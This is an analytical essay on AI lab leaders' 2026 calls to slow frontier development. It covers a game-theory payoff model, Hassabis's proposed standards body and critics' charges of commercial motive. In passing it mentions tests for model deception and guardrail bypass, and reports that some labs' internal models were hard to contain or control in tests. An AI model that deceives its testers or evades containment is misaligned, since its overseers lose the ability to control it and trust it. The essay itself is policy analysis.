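If lab B slows down, lab A gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to slow down doesn't solve it, because each lab gains by breaking its promise even when it is sure the other will keep its own.

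In the right-hand column, a lab that expects its rival to slow down does better by slowing too, scoring 4 instead of 3. Slowing is now stable once each lab trusts the other, but racing is also stable, because neither lab wants to slow down alone. With these scores, A should slow down if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

At Stanford, Hassabis said that the labs were in a "prisoners' dilemma", because a lab that takes more time to make something safe loses ground to one that just releases it. That situation matches the middle column. His answer to Chang fits the right-hand column better, and so does a remark he made to *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2026. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reports him saying that winning means helping humanity bring AGI into the world safely for everyone's benefit. Somebody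 who believes that would get little satisfaction from racing alone. But he also described competition between the companies as "pretty life or death for them", and a company in that position may well value racing alone at 5, whatever its scientists want.

If racing alone scores 3, outside inspectors who show each lab what the other is doing may be enough. If it scores 5, somebody has to punish racing. A penalty of more than 1 point would bring the score for racing alone below 4 and turn the dilemma into the game of trust. A penalty of more than 2 would make slowing the better choice whatever the other lab did.

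Cooperation is harder in both versions if a country stays outside the agreement. Suppose a foreign lab keeps racing, and A and B get only 1 each if they both slow down, because the danger arrives anyway and they have lost their lead. Each then does better by racing, even if racing alone is worth just 3 and they trust each other completely. If the foreign lab is years behind, the score for slowing together might fall only from 4 to 3.5, and the agreement could survive. Amodei wants chip controls to keep China that far behind. Hassabis's insistence on the whole world agreeing makes more sense if the outsider is close behind.

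### A standards body with the power to slow the labs

Hassabis's practical proposal is much more modest than a CERN-like project. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 14, 2026), he called on the United States to set up a standards body for the most capable models. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* that brokerage firms pay for FINRA and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

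At first, the labs would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test what the models can do in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas, and would look for deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own, which the labs would not see in advance. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its maker could deploy it in the American market. The rule could cover foreign and open models too.

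If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". Semafor read this as a possible mandated pause, but the essay is vaguer and doesn't say what would trigger a slowdown or what would happen to a lab that refused to join.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a majority of the watchdog's board to be independent and hoped the watchdog would be working before the end of the year. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he had briefed the Trump administration and the other labs, whose leaders he said agreed at a high level. A month earlier, an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's strongest models overnight, and the company took two and a half weeks to negotiate their release. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

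In the two-lab example, the voluntary stage would build trust, and the threat of losing the American market would be the penalty. But the review happens before release, so a lab could use a new model internally for months, including to build the next one, without showing it to anyone. Amodei's November proposals are stronger in that respect because they cover internal use. The penalty would also have little effect on a Chinese lab with no American customers.

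Hassabis nevertheless backed Amodei's September plan for pacing frontier AI development, writing on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). In October he was more cautious about government action. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that wrong regulation is worse than none, and that legislating before people understand the technology would almost certainly lead to wrong regulation, 澎湃新闻 reports. He had given the same reason at Stanford for wanting rules that can change quickly.

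### Shorter estimates and a new job

Hassabis's own timeline has moved closer to Amodei's. His standard for AGI is demanding, and at Davos it included working robots. In January 2026 he stood by an earlier estimate of a 50% chance by the end of the decade, though later in the same session he said "five to ten years", which suggests a slightly later date. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years. In May he told Axios that he expected it around 2030 and now saw 2029 as possible (*DeepMind CEO*), and at Stanford he said 2030, give or take a year.

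By October, Hassabis estimated that AGI was two to three years away. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes this as a narrowing of his earlier forecast. Two to three years from October 2026 means late 2028 to late 2029, so the middle of his range is about a year earlier than it was in May. The rest of the apparent change comes from the months that had passed. Hassabis no longer expects the five to ten years that Amodei envied in January, and no CERN-like project is being built.

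Hassabis also no longer runs Google DeepMind from day to day. On August 5, 2026, he and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become the lab's chair and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, while continuing to lead Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took charge of the lab and the Gemini models and reports to Pichai. Hassabis said he wanted time to influence what is to come, and he still advises the lab's leaders. But Pichai told staff in the same announcement, "We have to accelerate all this work". Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) notes that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and that several top researchers had left for rivals.

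### Whether the preference costs anything

Wright thought the answer at Davos was "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expects all the other companies to agree to a pause soon. A leader can therefore be praised for wanting to slow down without having to do it.

Google's conduct in the autumn gives this objection some force. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall, so it did not advance the frontier. But three weeks earlier, Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, had ranked first. Google also did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on November 9. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about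 serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

Elon Musk has taken a similar position. He signed the 2023 pause letter but founded the AI company xAI the same year. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause wasn't realistic. In September 2026 he too backed Amodei's plan.

The best reply is that a sincere person in a prisoner's dilemma should refuse to slow down alone, because doing so gives the lab a payoff of 0 and the race goes on without it. Google's releases are therefore weak evidence of whether Hassabis means what he says, since a sincere leader and an insincere one would both keep releasing models. Hassabis has also gone beyond answering a hypothetical question by writing and lobbying for a plan under which an outside body could keep Gemini off the American market.

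This is a good defense of the releases but a poor one of Google's absence from Paris. Signing would have committed the company to less than Hassabis had proposed in July, and would not have required it to slow down. He may have had no say in the decision. Labs can also act alone, as OpenAI did when it paused training in September and Anthropic did when it delayed a model by six weeks. Google would risk more by stating its preference for a slower path, and be easier to believe, if it published the exact terms on which it would slow down and let outsiders check whether it kept to them.

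## How commercial incentives are said to shape these views

Wright's complaint about Hassabis was that a preference is easy to state if nobody expects to act on it. Other critics go further and argue that money shapes what all three leaders say. The sums are large. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and its market value on November 30 was about $1.3 trillion, according to 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026).

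Critics make three separate charges but often don't distinguish between them. One is that leaders exaggerate how near superintelligence is because investors pay more for a company that is about to build it. The writer Brian Chau argued in 2023 that even warnings can help, because an AI company that calls itself dangerous sounds modest while telling everyone how powerful its products are. If leaders exaggerate, the dates they predict should keep passing without superintelligence arriving, and people with no commercial stake should forecast more accurately.

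Another charge is that the leaders are rationalizing. They may believe what they say, but they keep finding reasons to build AI because their companies depend on it. Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, made this argument in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). Leaders who are rationalizing would likely agree that slowing down will be right one day, but keep postponing that day and weaken any promise that starts to restrict them.

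The last charge is that the labs support regulation to protect themselves from rivals, which is known as regulatory capture. A trillion-dollar company can afford safety rules that would ruin a small one, and an agreement to slow down can look a lot like an agreement not to compete. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, has pressed this charge hardest. If it is true, the labs will ask for rules that burden others more than themselves.

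### How the leaders' forecasts have done

The best available test of exaggeration is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares several groups' predictions with about 18 months of actual progress. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, drew on a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the scenario *AI 2027*, his own March 2025 article, and a regular panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events.

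| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd, more bullish than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take people | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
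| AI solves a major open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The company leaders were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic, and then only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that when they said something would happen in six months, it happened in six to 18 months.

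What "a little" means depends on how the error grows with the length of the forecast. A one-year delay is short in absolute terms, but it triples the wait given in a six-month forecast. Amodei's January 2026 estimate of one to two years becomes one to three if the error stays at a year or less, and one to six if it grows in proportion to the forecast. Todd's rule covers short forecasts, so it doesn't show which is right.

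The comparison has other weaknesses. Panel members gave a number and a date, while leaders often speak loosely in interviews, so somebody has to decide afterwards what they predicted. The forecast errors also aren't independent, because one unexpectedly fast trend makes every forecast based on a slower trend wrong in the same direction. And most of the slower forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

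Other tallies give different results. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median respondent predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The same respondents were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The leaders did much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and found only one correct. The misses included Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, though investors do hear predictions of this kind.

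Amodei's main forecast has moved back somewhat. In January 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, he said that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Two months later, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was skeptical of that date and noted that no other AI company seemed to have an official one. By January 2026, Amodei's forecast of one to two years pointed to 2027 or early 2028. His forecast moved back by several months in a year, which is some evidence of exaggeration, but a date invented for fundraising could move back by a full year every year.

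At Davos in January 2026, Amodei, whose startup needed investors, gave a much earlier date than Hassabis, whose lab belongs to a very profitable company, as one would expect if fundraising shaped their forecasts. But by October Hassabis had shortened his estimate to two to three years, though Google had no new need to impress investors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey from April and May, also found that outside experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. Progress in AI is a simpler explanation than fundraising for such a widespread shift.

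Of the charges against the leaders, exaggeration therefore has the least support. They did err in the direction that suits them, but their forecasts were still more accurate than the superforecasters'.

### The oil company that promises to stop later

Alexander asked his readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, but drilling until then. He found such a promise more believable from OpenAI, because early chatbots do little harm in themselves, whereas every bit of warming makes things worse. But each release also brought the dangerous stage closer. The forecasting site Metaculus had recently moved its estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander thought the change was probably an overreaction.

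He also noticed that OpenAI's argument for gradual release didn't support its schedule. If the aim is to let society adapt, a company should wait until people have adapted to one model and researchers have learned what they can from it before releasing the next. But within three months of releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI had helped Microsoft launch a chatbot and was planning to announce GPT-4.

Alexander could think of better arguments for hurrying, including that careful labs should build a lead now and use it for safety work just before AI becomes dangerous. But he doubted that any lab could keep a lead that long, or that companies that had been racing would "turn into model citizens when the stakes get higher" instead of selling lucrative products.

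The leaders say the stakes are now higher, so 2026 is a fair test of that last step. Anthropic moved the wrong way in February 2026, when it dropped its unconditional 2023 promise to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It reasoned that stopping alone would do little good while rivals carried on. This is a very clear case of the pattern in Alexander's essay, in which a promise weakens as it begins to bind. In September, Berkowitz (2026) observed in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the company had gone back and forth on the value of slowing down by itself.

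The labs' actions in the autumn look more sincere, because a company merely making excuses would try to avoid them. OpenAI paused training, Anthropic delayed a model, and OpenAI put off its stock market listing beyond 2026 while it worked on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competition. The gap doesn't show whether Amodei is rationalizing, because a sincere leader in a prisoner's dilemma would leave much the same one. His response when Congress offers a rule that binds every American lab will be better evidence.

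Some people who build the models are less comfortable than their employers. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned about the danger to humanity. On November 24, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

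The Axios report makes it harder to dismiss the leaders' warnings as marketing, since employees who say in private that a product is unfit for release aren't helping to sell it. The report is much more consistent with rationalization, because the leaders share some of the worry but keep training models. But Axios relied on insiders' accounts, and it is unclear how many employees "many" refers to.

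### Sacks tells the labs to go ahead

Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March, responded within a day to Amodei's September essay. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes him telling the two companies that they are the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it". He said they were free to slow down and should do so.

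Sacks objected to what they wanted in return. Amodei had asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that the labs could discuss slowing down together. Sacks wrote that they wanted the exemption to "form a cartel". He also opposed a government approval process that would replace product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause. The next day he told Bloomberg that the labs seemed to be bargaining over a basic duty, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He was open to transparency rules and to audits by independent firms, but he doubted that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named, was independent.

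Sacks had already criticized Anthropic in July, saying the company "doesn't want to have the competition" from freely downloadable models (ChinaTechNews.com, *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). Venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read the September essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Opponents of monopoly who share little of Sacks's politics reached a similar view of the exemption. Hanley and Rao call the request "a ruse", but they still want safety talks and propose a way to structure them (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026). Sacks went further, suggesting that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

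Sacks is right that any lab can slow down without permission. Altman agreed within days that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption. But a lab that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. Sacks told the labs to agree, but antitrust law might forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. His advice works only if the law already allows that coordination. He evidently thinks it does, while Amodei thinks some of the coordination needs government support. A clear statement from the antitrust authorities would help settle this dispute.

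Liability is a weaker substitute for a slowdown than Sacks suggests. It deters a company from causing harm it would have to pay for. It deters much less if the damage would exceed the company's value, and no court could act after a disaster that killed everyone.

The details of Amodei's proposals give only mixed support to the charge that they protect leading labs from competition. As Parekh (2026) points out in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, the law Amodei outlined in November would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a startup with a modest model would be exempt. Some limits would also hurt the leader most. If a lab had to wait 14 days only when its model advanced the frontier, as under Anthropic's own rule, a rival two weeks behind could catch up without having to wait.

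Other parts of Anthropic's program suit its business well. Controls on chip exports hold back its Chinese competitors, and a power to block dangerous models could keep a strong open model off the market. The leaked draft bill would have spared it many state laws, though Amodei has since supported letting states be stricter. A policy can help Anthropic and still be a good idea, but its advice deserves the most suspicion on these issues.

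### The share price on November 30

If restraint is profitable, investors should welcome it, and at first glance they did. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Reuters reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading, at $98.85. They closed at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and gained 15.86% over the full day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). At the valuation above, the rise was worth roughly $190 billion.

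The essay probably explains little of that rise. The shares had already gained 11% on the previous trading day, Friday, November 27 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026). They were recovering from a low of $73.85 earlier that week, well under their initial offering price of $83. On Monday morning there was also a rumor that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations, and an analyst predicted growth of about 10% in a single month. The wider market explains only a little of the rise, since the Nasdaq rose 1.45%.

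Monday was also only the shares' seventh day of public trading, so nobody knows how much their price normally moves in a day. Even if the essay did move the price, investors may have been pleased by the prospect of rules that protect Anthropic, or relieved that the wait was 14 days rather than 90. A proper test would need several such announcements, with a prediction made before each one. The September essay can't be a second case because Anthropic had no listed shares then.

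The costs the labs bore are better evidence, though only the labs know their size. Anthropic had annualized revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October, or more than $9 billion over six weeks. A six-week training delay costs far less than that because the company keeps selling its existing models. It loses the extra revenue an earlier release would have brought in, and any customers who leave in the meantime. Anthropic has also made no permanent commitment to these measures, so it can end them if they become expensive. The company also benefited from the delay, during which it says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

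### The warnings in court

AI lab leaders' warnings about the technology's dangers have begun to carry a legal risk. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

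Whatever the court decides, the suit changes lab leaders' incentives. Even if Chau was right that warnings are a form of advertising, they now also help the plaintiffs, so a leader who cared only about money might start to say less. That would be bad for everyone else, because the public learns a good deal about the risks from the people who build the models.

### What a motive can and cannot prove

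Even if every suspicion about the leaders' motives is correct, superintelligence could still be two years away, and slowing down could still be wise. The leaders' critics have interests too. Jensen Huang, who played down the risks in September, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Palihapitiya invests in technology companies. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's plan while renting data centers to Anthropic. In *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a thread on Alexander's newsletter, a reader warns that when forecasters have a track record, adjusting trust in their forecasts by guessing at their motives is easy to justify and actively misleading. Todd's results support that warning.

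Some of the leaders' fears also predate their companies. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose lead author was Amodei, then at Google, described how AI systems could cause accidents by pursuing badly specified goals. So neither man invented his concern to sell a chatbot. This answers Chau better than it answers Alexander, because later in 2015 Altman co-founded a company to build what he feared, and OpenAI's early concern for safety didn't stop it from setting off the race that safety researchers had hoped to avoid.

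Critics who make all three charges can discount anything Altman says, because the charges predict opposite statements. They can say he is raising money when he says that AGI is close, rationalizing when he gives reasons to keep building it, and shutting out competitors when he asks for limits. A critic therefore has to choose one charge and name the evidence that would refute it. The rationalization charge would look wrong if a lab gave up its lead for safety without waiting for the others. The protection charge would look wrong if a lab backed a law that burdened it more than its rivals and kept backing it when the law was about to pass.
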